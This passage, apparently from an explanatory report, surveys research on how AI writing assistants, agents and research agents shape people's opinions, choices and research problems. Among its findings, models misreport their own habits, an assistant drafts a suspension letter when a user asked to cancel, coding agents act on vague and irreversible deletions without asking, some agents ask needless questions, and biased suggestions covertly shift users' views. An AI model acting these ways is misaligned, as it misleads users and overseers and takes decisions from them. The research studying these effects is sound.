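Co-writing tools extend autocomplete from queries to whole sentences. When the writer pauses, the software sends the text so far to a language model and displays a possible continuation at the cursor. The writer can accept it with a keystroke or keep typing. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) summarizes earlier research which found that people wrote more positive reviews with a positively skewed model, and that AI suggestions led Indian writers to describe their own festivals and food in more generic or exotic terms.

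Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) tested whether AI writing assistants can change people's opinions in *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*. They asked 1,506 people to write a post on whether social media is good for society. Some wrote alone, and others had an assistant set up to argue for one side. According to Waldron (2023), in *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions*, people with an assistant were twice as likely as those who wrote alone to write a paragraph that agreed with it. In a survey afterwards, they were also more likely to say they shared its opinion.

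A 2026 follow-up by Sterling Williams-Ceci and colleagues tested whether the arguments alone could explain this. *AI autocomplete suggestions covertly change how users think about important topics* (Dolan, 2026) describes two experiments with 2,582 people. In the first, some participants wrote about standardised tests in education with an assistant that favoured the tests, while others read a list of the assistant's arguments before writing alone. The assistant moved opinions by nearly half a point on a five-point scale, more than the list did. Opinions moved even among the roughly 30% of its users who accepted none of its words. In the second experiment, the researchers recorded people's views on topics such as the death penalty weeks in advance, and those views also shifted towards the assistant's side. The researchers took their final measure of opinions shortly after the task, so it is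 not yet known whether such shifts last.

AI wording can also misrepresent people whose opinions have not changed. *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026) found that AI assistance made writers seem more politically extreme and less open to changing their minds. The 1,501 writers in the main study were less willing to accept these two distortions than the others it found, such as seeming clearer.

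### How a rejected suggestion can still choose the topic

In *Reactive Writers*, Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues (2026) investigated how suggestions have these effects. They interviewed 19 people while showing them replays of their writing sessions, and analysed logs of 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment.

The interviews show a common sequence. A suggestion appears while the writer is still thinking, and the writer stops to read it. The writer's question changes from "What do I think?" to the easier "Do I agree with this?" If the writer roughly agrees, they accept the text and then add personal examples or rephrase it, usually keeping the main idea. One participant had planned to write mostly about the benefits of social media, but accepted a series of critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong".

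The assistant's suggestions also set the topic for two participants who disliked them and wrote counterarguments. A log of accepted and rejected suggestions would record these as cases where the person overruled the assistant.

In the logs, people with an assistant took about 31% of their text from it but finished only about 7.5% faster, presumably because they spent time evaluating suggestions. Seeing at least one suggestion on a topic multiplied the odds of writing about it by about 4. For example, if 20% of people would otherwise have mentioned addiction, about 50% would mention it after seeing a suggestion about it. When the researchers counted only words that people had written themselves, seeing a suggestion multiplied the odds by 1.65, which would raise 20% to about 29%.

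These odds probably overstate the effect. The assistant continued whatever the writer had typed, so someone already writing about loneliness would tend to receive suggestions about loneliness. The comparison between groups is better evidence, because the original researchers assigned people to assistants at random. People with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction and bullying, while those with the favourable one wrote more about global connections. Bhat and colleagues also note that the assistant was deliberately biased and made frequent suggestions, and that a more neutral or less intrusive one may have weaker effects.

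### Did people notice?

In the follow-up experiments, most people who saw biased suggestions called the assistant reasonable and balanced, and denied that it had influenced them. Warning people before they wrote or telling them about the bias afterwards did not reduce the shift. "Nothing helped", Mor Naaman, one of the researchers, told Scientific American in *AI autocomplete doesn’t just change how you write*.

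The interviews suggest that most writers missed the assistant's influence because they felt in control, since they could reject or edit anything. One argued that the assistant could not have influenced them because they had not used all its suggestions. But writers had no control over which suggestions they saw. A few participants did notice the influence, including one who found the suggestions suspiciously positive and another who realised while watching the replay that their thoughts had turned towards the disadvantages.

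### Options people would have missed

This evidence is compatible with AI often improving the options people consider. One of Bhat and colleagues' participants said they would not have thought of misinformation or hate speech on their own, and another agreed with points that had not occurred to them. Generic agents chose a wider range of films, books and podcasts for people than people chose for themselves. A manager who can think of only two ways to reduce overpayments is better off with a list of six, even if an expert could have named ten.

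Whether AI widens or narrows an option set therefore depends on what the person would have considered without it. The metaphor experiment suggests that people could get both benefits by writing down their own ideas before they ask the AI. The manager would then know what the AI had added, and would notice if its list left out an idea they already had. This takes time, and many people turn to AI because they have no ideas yet.

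The benefit of new options also doesn't justify a hidden slant in how the system selects them. The participant who learned about misinformation from the critical assistant might have learned about something else from the favourable one.

### Showing the choices behind an answer

Since warnings have failed, researchers have looked for ways to change the tools. Bhat and colleagues recommend showing suggestions at the cursor only when the writer's direction is already clear. Suggestions that might change the topic or the writer's position could appear less often, in a sidebar that shows several alternatives together.

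Ye, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Navigating the Conceptual Multiverse*, try to show people the choices that lead to an answer. In their example, a person asks a language model whether we should fear death, and it replies that fear is natural but not useful. The model has replaced the question with an easier one about usefulness. Their system, which adapts multiverse analysis from statistics, would first ask how to approach the question. The person might choose to focus on what death takes away, or on what it is like to live knowing that one will die. Each option leads to further questions and eventually to an answer. The person can go back and choose differently, or start from an answer and trace the choices behind it.

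One AI agent generates this tree of questions, a second checks it and a third repairs it. The second agent checks, among other things, whether an option commits the user to more than it states and whether the agent can generate a plausible option that is missing. Trees for philosophical questions averaged 60 decisions and 140 answers. The researchers adjusted the checks with one expert in each field, after which the checks matched that expert's verdicts on 91% of new test cases.

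They tried the system with 15 students at their university, five in each of three fields. The philosophy students each wrote a short essay after talking to ChatGPT, then used the new system and revised the essay. One reversed their answer, two changed a definition or conclusion, one kept their answer but separated several meanings of the question, and one only added open questions. Every student used ChatGPT first, so some might have made similar changes after another 20 minutes with it. One student thought getting the same result from ChatGPT would have taken about ten times as much work.

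Some students found so many options hard to handle. One called the system "overwhelming", and another worried about "abdicating my inquiry to the structure". The second worry applies to the remedy too, because an AI still writes the questions and the options. The check for missing options can find only those the checking model can generate, much as the AI analysts in an earlier section could all choose a straight-line trend without flagging it. If the manager of the benefits office asked such a system how to reduce overpayments, it could produce dozens of methods but no question about whether the office should be looking for underpaid claimants instead.

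## Gaps in instructions and how AI agents fill them

Once people have chosen what to do, they can give the work to an AI agent, a system that takes a series of actions towards a goal with little or no step-by-step direction. The agent then has to decide anything they didn't specify. An instruction is underspecified when it leaves open choices that affect whether the result is what the person wanted.

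Suppose the manager of the benefits office tells an agent to book her a trip to a two-day conference in another city. She doesn't say:

- whether to go by train or plane
- whether to leave the evening before or early on the first day
- whether to return on the last evening or the next morning
- whether to buy a refundable ticket or a cheaper one
- whether to stay near the venue or in the city centre
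- whether to pay for breakfast at the hotel

Six choices with two answers each allow 2<sup>6</sup>, or 64, trips, and every one of them follows the instruction. Suppose the manager dislikes flying, needs a refundable ticket and has to be home on the last evening, but doesn't mind about the rest. Only 8 of the 64 trips suit her, so an agent that chose at random would book a suitable one an eighth of the time. An agent that guessed each of her three preferences correctly 80% of the time would get all three right only about half the time (0.8<sup>3</sup> = 0.512). The agent could find out her preferences with three questions, but it would need to know which three of the six choices matter to her.

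### Why nobody writes a complete instruction

Economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in contracts. A complete contract would specify what each side must do and what it would receive in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) explains why this is routinely impossible. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas on Tuesday for $200 doesn't cover a hurricane that destroys the crop. People fail to foresee some situations and decide that others aren't worth the time to write down. Some terms are too vague for a court to enforce. People also leave some terms open because they expect to know more later.

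Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield apply these reasons to reward functions, the formulas used to score outcomes when training an AI system. Most of the reasons apply equally well to typed requests. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (2026) adds that people often leave out what seems obvious to them. For example, the manager might not mention the last evening because she is always home that night.

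Incomplete contracts between people work because law and custom supply implied terms. A worker paid only to carry boxes across a room will walk around a vase, since breaking it could mean paying for it or losing the job. A robot rewarded only for moving boxes gains no reward for avoiding the vase. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conjecture that AI systems will need to consult outside norms in a similar way. They doubt that developers could build in a fixed list of norms, because the right action depends on the situation. If the boxes held urgently needed medical equipment, for example, people might not care about the vase.

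An agent booking a manager's trip can infer from custom that the hotel shouldn't be two hours from the conference, but not whether the manager wants a refundable ticket. When custom doesn't fill a gap, economists ask who should have the authority to decide what the contract leaves out. In practice, an AI agent has that authority unless it asks the manager to decide.

### Asking, stating an assumption or saying nothing

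When an agent reaches a gap, it can ask, make an assumption and say so, or make an assumption silently.

| What the agent does | Cost to the user | What the user still decides |
|---|---|---|
| Asks and waits | An interruption, and a delay until the user answers | The choice itself, before anything happens |
| Assumes and says so | Time to read the assumption, and to redo the work if it is wrong | Whether to accept the assumption, if there is still time to change it |
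| Assumes silently | Nothing at first, but possibly a lot once the mistake comes to light | Nothing, unless the user spots the assumption |

Asking the user doesn't give them full control either, because the agent writes the question. *How Systems Treat Intent* (2026) points out that when a system offers a short, fixed list of answers, the user can't give an answer that isn't on it.

*AgentHabit* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 86 everyday tasks with simulated users and recorded how each handled missing information. Most GPT and Claude models tended to state their assumptions, while Qwen and Google's models often left them unstated. In one of the paper's examples, a travel plan assumes the user has a car without saying so. Someone who relies on public transport might book accommodation before noticing.

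Models' descriptions of their own habits are unreliable. In a questionnaire, 14 of the models said 62% of the time that they typically carry on and state their assumptions clearly, but on the tasks they did so only about 36% of the time.

Users may not catch an unwanted choice when they review the finished work. Yang (2026), in *When History Overrides Intent*, tested a more serious fault than filling a gap. The user told the assistant to cancel something, but it wrote a letter asking for a suspension, and 75% of the people who received this letter sent it. Some may have come to prefer a suspension, but 11 of those who sent the letter still said at the end that they wanted to cancel.

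### How often agents notice a gap

In *Ambig-SWE* (2025), Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues tested whether coding agents can tell a vague task from a complete one. They took 500 real bug reports and had a language model write a shorter, vaguer version of each. The agents could question a simulated user who had the full report. In the table, a missed gap is a vague task on which the agent asked nothing, and a needless question is one about a complete task. Each cell gives the rate when agents were told only that they could ask, then the rate when they were told that asking was critical to success.

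| Model | Missed gaps | Needless questions |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44%, then 18% | 8%, then 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81%, then 10% | 0%, then 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57%, then 6% | 46%, then 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100%, then 100% | 0%, then 0% |

Stronger encouragement made Llama ask about nearly everything, whether or not anything was missing. Only Claude Sonnet 4 improved on both measures.

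When the researchers required the agents to ask questions, the agents solved up to 74% more vague tasks, an increase that would take an agent from 20 tasks in 100 to about 35. By asking, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports. It asked about four questions per task, while Qwen 3 Coder needed six to get a similar amount of information. Claude needed fewer because it searched the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Real users would probably be less patient than the simulated one.

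Those models are now old, but newer ones still miss many gaps. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that search the web and write long reports with citations. On the vaguest questions, GPT-5.4 asked for clarification 13–18% of the time, depending on the question set, and showed no sign of noticing the gap 55–74% of the time. Two smaller agents asked at most 2% of the time. Scores for how well the reports met the original need fell by 26–65%, although the citations supported their claims about as well as before.

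One question, for example, was about using an inhaled drug to treat bleeding after tonsil surgery. When the researchers removed the mention of surgery, the report shifted towards bleeding in the lungs, and its score halved. A reader who checked every citation in that report might find nothing wrong.

Reports that stated an assumption often lost more quality than those that gave no sign the agent had noticed a gap. Wen and colleagues suggest that agents may notice mainly the larger gaps, which are harder to fill correctly. The difference therefore doesn't mean that stating assumptions lowers quality.

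A similar problem affects measures of task completion. In *AM-Bench* (2026), leaving constraints out of a request or making them ambiguous lowered the completion rate by only 2.1 percentage points but lowered compliance with those constraints by 73 points.

### When the gap is the target of a deletion

A wrong guess matters more when the agent can change a live system. Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, gave agents 69 kinds of routine maintenance task, such as deleting old files or undoing a software release, and turned off the step that asks a person to approve each action. When the request named a unique target and the agent acted, it did the right thing and nothing more in 68% of runs. This fell to 9% with the vaguest descriptions of the target.

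The agents were hardly more cautious when a mistake would be serious. They acted in 65.5% of runs where the damage would be contained, and in 64.0% where it would spread to a shared system and be irreversible. The share of runs in which they asked a question ranged from 1.7% to 44.5%, depending on the model and the software around it. One model asked in 32% of runs in its own company's software but in only 10.5% in another program. The researchers suspect that the first program makes it easier for the model to ask. If so, the program's designers influenced how often users got to decide.

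### Gaps that the user cannot fill

Asking the user doesn't help an agent when the user doesn't know the answer. *Instructions Are Evidence, Not Objectives* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined 100 real conversations between users and coding agents. In 56% of them, the first instruction left out something that turned out to be necessary. But the agent could have examined the project and worked out 52% of the useful requirements that users added later.

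In one example, an online shop's payments keep timing out, and the owner asks for software that retries them. The shop's records show that most of the timed-out payments had gone through, so following the instruction literally would charge customers twice. The owner doesn't know this, so couldn't have mentioned it even if asked.

Liu and colleagues built 64 tasks of this kind and tested eight leading models. Success rates were 53 to 67 percentage points lower with the partial instruction than with a full one. An agent that found and prevented the duplicate charges would be filling a gap without asking, but it would hardly be taking a decision away from the owner, who presumably never wanted to charge anyone twice.

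### Clarifying questions and important decisions

*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 general-purpose models on six kinds of behaviour that support people's control over their own lives. Each test is a simulated user message, and another model marks the reply out of 10. The results below are average marks given as percentages, so they don't show how often a model asked a clarifying question.

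In the clarifying-questions test, the message leaves out crucial information, and a model loses 4 marks if it doesn't ask about the most important gap. The average score was 24.2%. Twelve older models scored below 10%, while the newest four scored between 62% and 81%, so developers seem able to change this behaviour.

Another test covers gaps that people create deliberately. The user asks the model to make a major life decision, such as whether to leave a job, and promises to act on the answer. Models consistently left the decision to the user in early trials, so the researchers added reasons for the model to decide, such as the user's stress. With these additions, the average score was 39.2%, ranging from 59.5% for Anthropic's models to 17.8% for xAI's. Models typically expressed some hesitation, then recommended a course of action.

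A low mark isn't always a fault, because a person can reasonably want a recommendation and can still ignore it. The researchers worry that people who rely on a model for such a decision after one brief exchange may become less the source of their own actions.

### How often agents stop and people interrupt

Evidence from real use comes mainly from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study of its coding agent, Claude Code. The agent stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it. It asked more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 35% were to offer a choice between approaches and 13% were to clarify a vague or incomplete request.

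People with about 10 sessions of experience interrupted the agent in 5% of turns, and more experienced users did so in about 9%. A turn is a stretch of work between one message and the next stop. Experienced users also let the agent act without step-by-step approval in more than 40% of sessions, compared with about 20% for newer users. Anthropic attributes both patterns to people moving from approving every action to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction.

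These interruptions show that people can fill gaps while the agent works, but only gaps they notice. The study can't show how many gaps the agent filled without stopping. Anthropic acknowledges that the agent may stop at the wrong moments or ask unnecessary questions.

### Agents that spend money and send messages

Consumer agents now make such choices outside software projects. On 2 December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (2026). Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts a user connects, and can do so without being prompted.

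Suppose the manager asks an agent like this to buy a colleague a leaving present for up to £40 and invite the team to a lunch. The agent still has to choose the present, the shop, the delivery date, the restaurant and the tone of the invitation, and decide who counts as part of the team. If the agent acts on its own initiative, it may also decide to hold a lunch in the first place.

It is less useful for the agent to state an assumption afterwards here than in a draft report, because the manager can return the present but can't unsend an invitation that left out two people. She has more influence if she sets limits in advance, for example by requiring the agent to show her every message before sending it. The £40 limit works like the cutoff in her own office, since she sets it once and it applies to presents she never sees.

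### Would constant questions be worse?

Many people use an agent so that they don't have to make every choice. Sturgeon and colleagues accept that experienced users may know their request is ambiguous and still prefer an immediate answer based on assumptions. Asking too many questions can also make the answers worthless. Ji and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission requests, a rate Anthropic connected with approval fatigue.

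This is a good argument against asking about everything, but agents can choose their questions. By the same reasoning as for thresholds, a question is worth asking if

*p* × *L* > *c*

where *p* is the chance that the agent's assumption is wrong, *L* is the cost of the mistake and *c* is the cost of answering. If a question takes the manager one minute and the wrong ticket would take her an hour to sort out, the agent should ask whenever it is more than 1/60 likely to be wrong. If a missing breakfast would cost her only two minutes, it should ask only if it is more likely than not to be wrong. For choices that are easy to reverse, a stated assumption is often the best compromise.

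Agents aren't yet good at choosing which questions to ask. *CONTRA* (2026) reports that coding agents left to decide for themselves often miss necessary ones. Its method first looks for many possible questions, then filters out the unnecessary ones. With a limit of five questions per task, the method was better than three others at balancing asking necessary questions with avoiding unnecessary ones, for all four agents tested.

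### When silence takes a decision away

*How Systems Treat Intent* distinguishes gaps the user has left open from gaps where the user has a specific answer in mind but hasn't stated it. An agent that silently picks a hotel only saves the manager effort if she doesn't mind where she stays. But if it books her a flight when she already had another way of travelling in mind, it has overruled her preference. A prompt in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (2026) has the agent test for this difference by considering whether a real user would be satisfied with any valid option.

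The test is harder to apply when the user has never thought about the choice, because she may form a strong preference only once she sees the alternatives. If the agent makes such a choice without telling her, she loses the most influence when the choice matters, she is unlikely to notice it and she can't easily undo it.

Even when no user loses anything, someone else may gain influence. If 10,000 people don't mind which of two similar hotels they stay in, and their agents all choose the same one, the company that built the agents has determined which hotel gets the business.

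Suppose the manager now asks an agent to list the 200 claims most worth inspecting. One claim has a 40% chance of a £100 overpayment, or £40 on average, and another has a 10% chance of a £2,000 overpayment, or £200 on average. The first ranks higher by likelihood and the second by expected amount. If the agent ranks by likelihood without saying so, it has chosen the office's target, and staff could review every claim on the list without discovering that it made a choice. If the agent explained at the top of the list how it ranked the claims, the manager could change the ranking method.

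## Automated modelling and AI research agents that choose problems

Software could build models automatically long before AI agents existed, but a person had to name the target first.

### What automated machine learning searches over

Automated machine learning, or AutoML, is software that tries many ways of building a model and keeps the one that does best in testing. Auto-WEKA, an early system that Chris Thornton and colleagues described in 2013, searched through 39 classification methods, the settings of each method, and ways of selecting which facts about a case the model should use. To test a method *A* with settings λ, such software can split the past cases into *k* parts and train the model *k* times, leaving out a different part each time. It then looks for the method and settings with the lowest average loss:

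(1/*k*) × (*L*<sub>1</sub>(*A*, λ) + *L*<sub>2</sub>(*A*, λ) + … + *L*<sub>*k*</sub>(*A*, λ))

Here *L*<sub>1</sub> is the loss, a measure of error, on the first part after training on all the others. The software varies only *A* and λ. A person supplies the data, the outcome to predict and the measure of error.

The choice of measure can affect which model the software picks as much as the search does. At the rates in the earlier threshold example, 140 of the benefits office's 1,000 monthly claims contain an overpayment. Suppose the manager tells the software to maximise accuracy. A model that labels every claim "correct" is right 86% of the time. A model that flags only the 100 claims at score 10 finds 45 overpayments, but it also flags 55 correct claims and misses 95 overpayments, so it is right 85% of the time. The software would pick the model that flags no claims. If the manager had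 told it to maximise the number of overpayments found in 200 inspections, it would have rejected that model.

### Agents that supply more of the inputs

Data-science agents write their own code, so they can invent features and methods that no developer listed in advance. In *MLE-bench* (2025), Chan and colleagues tested agents on 75 competitions from Kaggle, a website where data scientists compete to build the best model. The agents decided how to build and check their models, but each competition supplied the data, target and scoring rule. Kanke notes in *rTaste* (2026) that several other benchmarks for research agents also supply the problem.

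Two 2026 studies let agents make more of the decisions. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner let agents create their own training data. Kanke gave agents a recent paper on language technology and let them choose what to investigate, which statistic to measure and what result would count as a success.

| System | Problem | Data | Measure of success | Method |
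|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-WEKA | People | People | People | Software, from a fixed list |
| Agents in MLE-bench | People | People | People | Agents |
| Chen and colleagues' agents | People | Agents for training, people for testing | People | Agents |
| Kanke's agents | Agents, starting from a paper Kanke picked | Agents | Agents | Agents |

People can also set the problem but lose control over the choice of measure. For example, Gao and Xiao's agents had to test a hypothesis about trading volume, and they decided for themselves whether to count dollars or shares.

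Research involves at least four tasks: choosing a problem, proposing an approach, carrying out the work and judging the result. AI has made the clearest progress in carrying out the work.

### Running the work

OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (November 2026) covers how the company's own researchers use agents. OpenAI estimates that agents working without help completed 46% of delegated tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) summarises these estimates.

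Researchers also changed which tasks they delegated, which alone can substantially change the overall success rate. Suppose agents complete 60% of easy tasks and 20% of hard ones. If the share of easy tasks rises from 10% to 65%, the overall success rate rises from 24% to 46% although the agents are no better. OpenAI's agents almost certainly improved, since an earlier analysis found rising success at several levels of difficulty, but the November figures don't measure by how much.

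Success also varies with the type of work. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the running of finished models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The view inside OpenAI* (September 2026) found that over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the previous six months involved at least one human intervention.

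Anthropic instead measures how much of its AI research and development work Claude "leads", meaning that Claude completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. The Rundown AI reports that this share rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, a figure that relies partly on Claude's own ratings. An engineer who writes a broad prompt may have left the approach to Claude, but has still chosen the task.

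### Proposing an approach

Chen and colleagues built research agents from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and assigned them to correct ten alignment failures, which are unwanted behaviours such as deception or agreeing with a user's mistaken belief. Each agent proposed a way to retrain a small language model, trained it for about 30 minutes and received the model's scores on three to five tests. The agent repeated this for up to 48 hours, while four other agents worked on the same failure and shared their results.

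For comparison, 28 people with experience of safety research each spent up to eight hours devising a method. They submitted 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours. But the agents' best method was the best of roughly 150 scored attempts, while the people submitted only about four ideas per failure and could not revise them after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues therefore don't treat this as a direct comparison.

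They also started 30 runs from a researcher's idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Both groups did about equally well, so these agents did not seem to need a person to pick the approach, at least when they had already read a survey of published methods and people had set the objective.

That objective shaped the results. For each test, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the model's original score and a perfect score a method had closed. They then took the geometric mean across the tests, which for two tests is the square root of the two results multiplied together. Suppose one method closes 90% of the gap on one test and 10% on another, while a rival closes 40% on both. The first method has the higher ordinary average, 50% to 40%, but the rival has the higher geometric mean, 40% to 30%. Chen and colleagues chose the geometric mean to reward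 methods that improved scores on every test. The agents produced 1,601 methods, far too many for people to check by rerunning them, so much of the human influence on the results came through the formula.

Agents do less well when they can't try an idea and see its score. *IdeaTaste* (2026) had six language models write more than 90,000 research proposals from literature that stopped in 2025, then compared them with what the same research communities published in 2026. The proposals matched the communities' topics and general methods, but rarely the concrete approaches that researchers went on to use. Experts who did not know which proposals came from AI marked the AI proposals down most for expected success. AI ideas that no human paper shared did worst, which suggests that the models had not simply found opportunities that people had missed.

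These findings are compatible, because an agent that can make 150 attempts doesn't need to predict which one will work. Agents are also getting more efficient. In *TasteVal*, Jaffe and Sherburn (2026) held the research problem fixed and measured how much computing a model needed for its experiments to reach an expert's score. The efficiency of the leading models has doubled about every three months since December 2025, compared with every 14 months before that. Because the study used only eight tasks, the three-month figure is uncertain and could be anywhere from 1.7 to 5 months.

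### The Navier–Stokes credit dispute

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow. In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for settling whether a flow that starts out smooth always stays smooth. The mathematician Charles Fefferman, who wrote the official statement of the problem, allowed several kinds of answer, including an example of a flow that breaks down under a smooth outside force.

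On 8 September 2026 OpenAI published a solution of that kind, with a computer-checked proof. About 10,000 AI agents found the solution in 88 hours, Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026). The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, who works for its competitor Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool in the preceding two months could not have influenced its model.

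Both sides agree on who posed the problem, and the computer check confirms the result regardless of who thought of the method. They disagree only about where the approach came from. If Buckmaster is right, an important human contribution came before the 88 hours began, and a log of the agents' work might not include it. If OpenAI is right, the approach did not come from Buckmaster, but it would still be unclear how much OpenAI's staff contributed.

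Fefferman's wording also affected what counted as a solution 26 years later. If the official statement had allowed only unforced flows, OpenAI's September proof would not have solved the prize problem. On 20 November Buckmaster and Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that a flow can also break down with no outside force. Terence Tao discussed their proof in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026).

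### Judging proposals and results

The worth of a research proposal can't be checked mechanically the way a proof can. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) built TASTE, a benchmark in which a model chooses the better of two AI safety proposals. Experienced researchers scored the proposals, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores. The benchmark contains 92 pairs on which they felt strongly. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed with them 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. When Sarah Wang reran the test with newer models in November, two scored near chance and one below it (*GPT-6.2 Astra scores below chance on TASTE...*, 2026).

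A model that guessed on all 92 pairs would score between about 40% and 60% in 19 tests out of 20, so even the best result is only weak evidence of skill. A reader of *TASTE* on the forum LessWrong objected that neither the people nor the models had enough resources to form a considered opinion. The benchmark measures agreement with experts, who can be wrong. Kanke cites an earlier study in which AI-generated ideas lost their advantage over human ideas once researchers carried them out.

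*The Tasteful Agent* (2026) asked models to choose between two options at points in research and engineering projects. The best model scored 59.7%. This is considerably better than the similar TASTE score, because a model had to choose correctly with the options in both orders, and guessing each time would score only 25%.

Models may also be too generous in judging research proposals. *SoundnessBench* (Ho, Liu and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,099 machine-learning proposals assembled from conference submissions, with reviewers' soundness scores. Kanke reports that the models in that study were strongly biased towards approval. Such a model would give a laboratory little help in deciding which ideas to drop.

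Finished work also needs judging. OpenAI released a large set of mathematical results from an internal model on 6 October 2026. The next day it withdrew three manuscripts after finding a sign error and revised 14 others, according to The Rundown AI. Many of the proofs had versions that a computer could check, but most fields of research have no similar check.

People can fall behind when AI produces work faster than they can read it. In *We Ran a Research Sprint with AI* (2026), Sankaran and Banerjee gave 12 AI researchers, in three teams, 100 minutes to produce an empirical paper on a question the organisers had set. Observers logged 33 exchanges with AI tools. They recorded that the teams accepted one output, modified five and rejected none, but recorded no verdict on the other 27. The override rate among recorded verdicts was zero, but participants said they had pressed on instead of checking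 the work. The observers may have missed some verdicts, and with no comparison group, the study can't separate the effect of AI from that of the deadline. One team decided to design its experiment without AI, which may have done more to preserve its influence than rejecting a few outputs would have.

### Will people keep the choice of problem?

People at OpenAI still set research priorities and decide which ideas to pursue, according to the company's September report. High-level planning made up a minimal share of what the company's agents wrote. Kanke cites a risk assessment in which METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found no evidence that any of four leading AI companies relied on agents to set research agendas or make budget decisions.

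The METR finding is better evidence than the share of planning in the agents' output. OpenAI measured that output in tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. Naming a problem takes a dozen tokens, while the code to investigate it may take millions, so planning would be a tiny share even if agents chose every problem.

Kanke's experiment tests the choice of problem more directly. Six models proposed 415 small experiments based on seven papers. Of those that other agents could run, 66% built on the paper, 24% checked one of its claims and 5% opened a new direction. For one paper, the four larger models all wrote down the same experiment first, both when working alone and when working as a team. Many laboratories might end up studying the same things if they asked these models what to study.

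The agents weren't good at choosing among their own proposals either. Their top choice was the experiment rated most valuable more often than a random pick would be, but Kanke found no evidence that it was better than taking the experiment the agent had written first. However, AI models made all these judgements of value and novelty. The study also had no human comparison group, and people who start from a single paper may seldom open a new direction either.

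Other evidence suggests that AI already influences the choice of problem. In *Science at the Frontier*, Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026) analysed over half a million messages to ChatGPT from 1,819 academic scientists. The scientists often asked the AI to propose what to investigate when they were exploring directions, but when developing a specific question they typically supplied it themselves and asked the AI to refine or evaluate it. OpenAI's web summary of the study reports that 68% of the scientists used ChatGPT to develop research ideas. The scientists had enrolled in a ChatGPT plan, so the figure for scientists in general is probably lower. All three researchers work for OpenAI.

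OpenAI staff credited people with the ideas behind GPT-6 Astra that they discussed, but said the company's coding agent had helped generate key insights for training GPT-6.2 Astra. Those insights concern how to approach the problem more than which problem to choose. Still, one researcher told the company they had "no confidence" that their edge in ideas would last.

The choice of which problem to research depends on what people value. No experiment can show whether a hospital should study back pain or a rare childhood cancer. That is a good reason for people to make the choice, but it doesn't guarantee that they will. A busy research director may ask an agent for five promising problems and pick one. The director would then have the same limited control as the manager who picked from a shortlist of three.

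To find out how much an AI influences which problems they study, researchers could list their own candidates before consulting it. Suppose a laboratory funds 20 projects in a year, and 12 of them appear on an AI's list. If the researchers had already listed nine of those 12, the AI contributed at most three problems that they would otherwise have missed, rather than all 12. It might still have influenced their decision to fund the other nine. The laboratory could test for that influence by showing the AI's list to a randomly selected half of its teams and comparing what the two halves chose to study.

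If people are still choosing the problems, the two halves should fund similar ones, and teams should keep rejecting many of the AI's suggestions even as agents get better at running experiments. If AI is taking over the choice, the difference between what the two halves fund should grow with each new model, and budgets should increasingly follow the AI's ranking.

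## Measuring influence stage by stage

If a laboratory showed an AI's list of problems to half its teams, it would learn how much the list affects the choice of problem, but not whether that choice matters more than the design of the experiments or the standard of success. To compare stages, researchers have counted how many decisions each party made, traced who introduced each requirement, and varied the stages to see how much the result changes. These methods can give quite different answers about the same work.

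### Counting who made each decision

Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions by about 235,000 people between October 2025 and April 2026. A language model read each transcript and listed its "meaningful decisions". It classified each decision as planning (what to do, which approach to take, what counts as finished) or execution (which files to change, what code to write, which commands to run), then credited the decision to the user or to Claude.

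On average, people made about 70% of the planning decisions and 20% of the execution decisions. For example, a shop owner might decide that the website needs discount codes that expire after a month, while Claude decides how to store and check them.

The number of actions Claude took after each message also varied with who made the decisions. It averaged about 10, but fell to about eight in sessions where users made over 80% of the execution decisions and rose to about 16 where Claude made over 80% of the planning decisions. A long run of actions doesn't necessarily mean the user has lost control, however. Messages from users whom the model rated as experts in the task led to about 12 actions, compared with five for novices.

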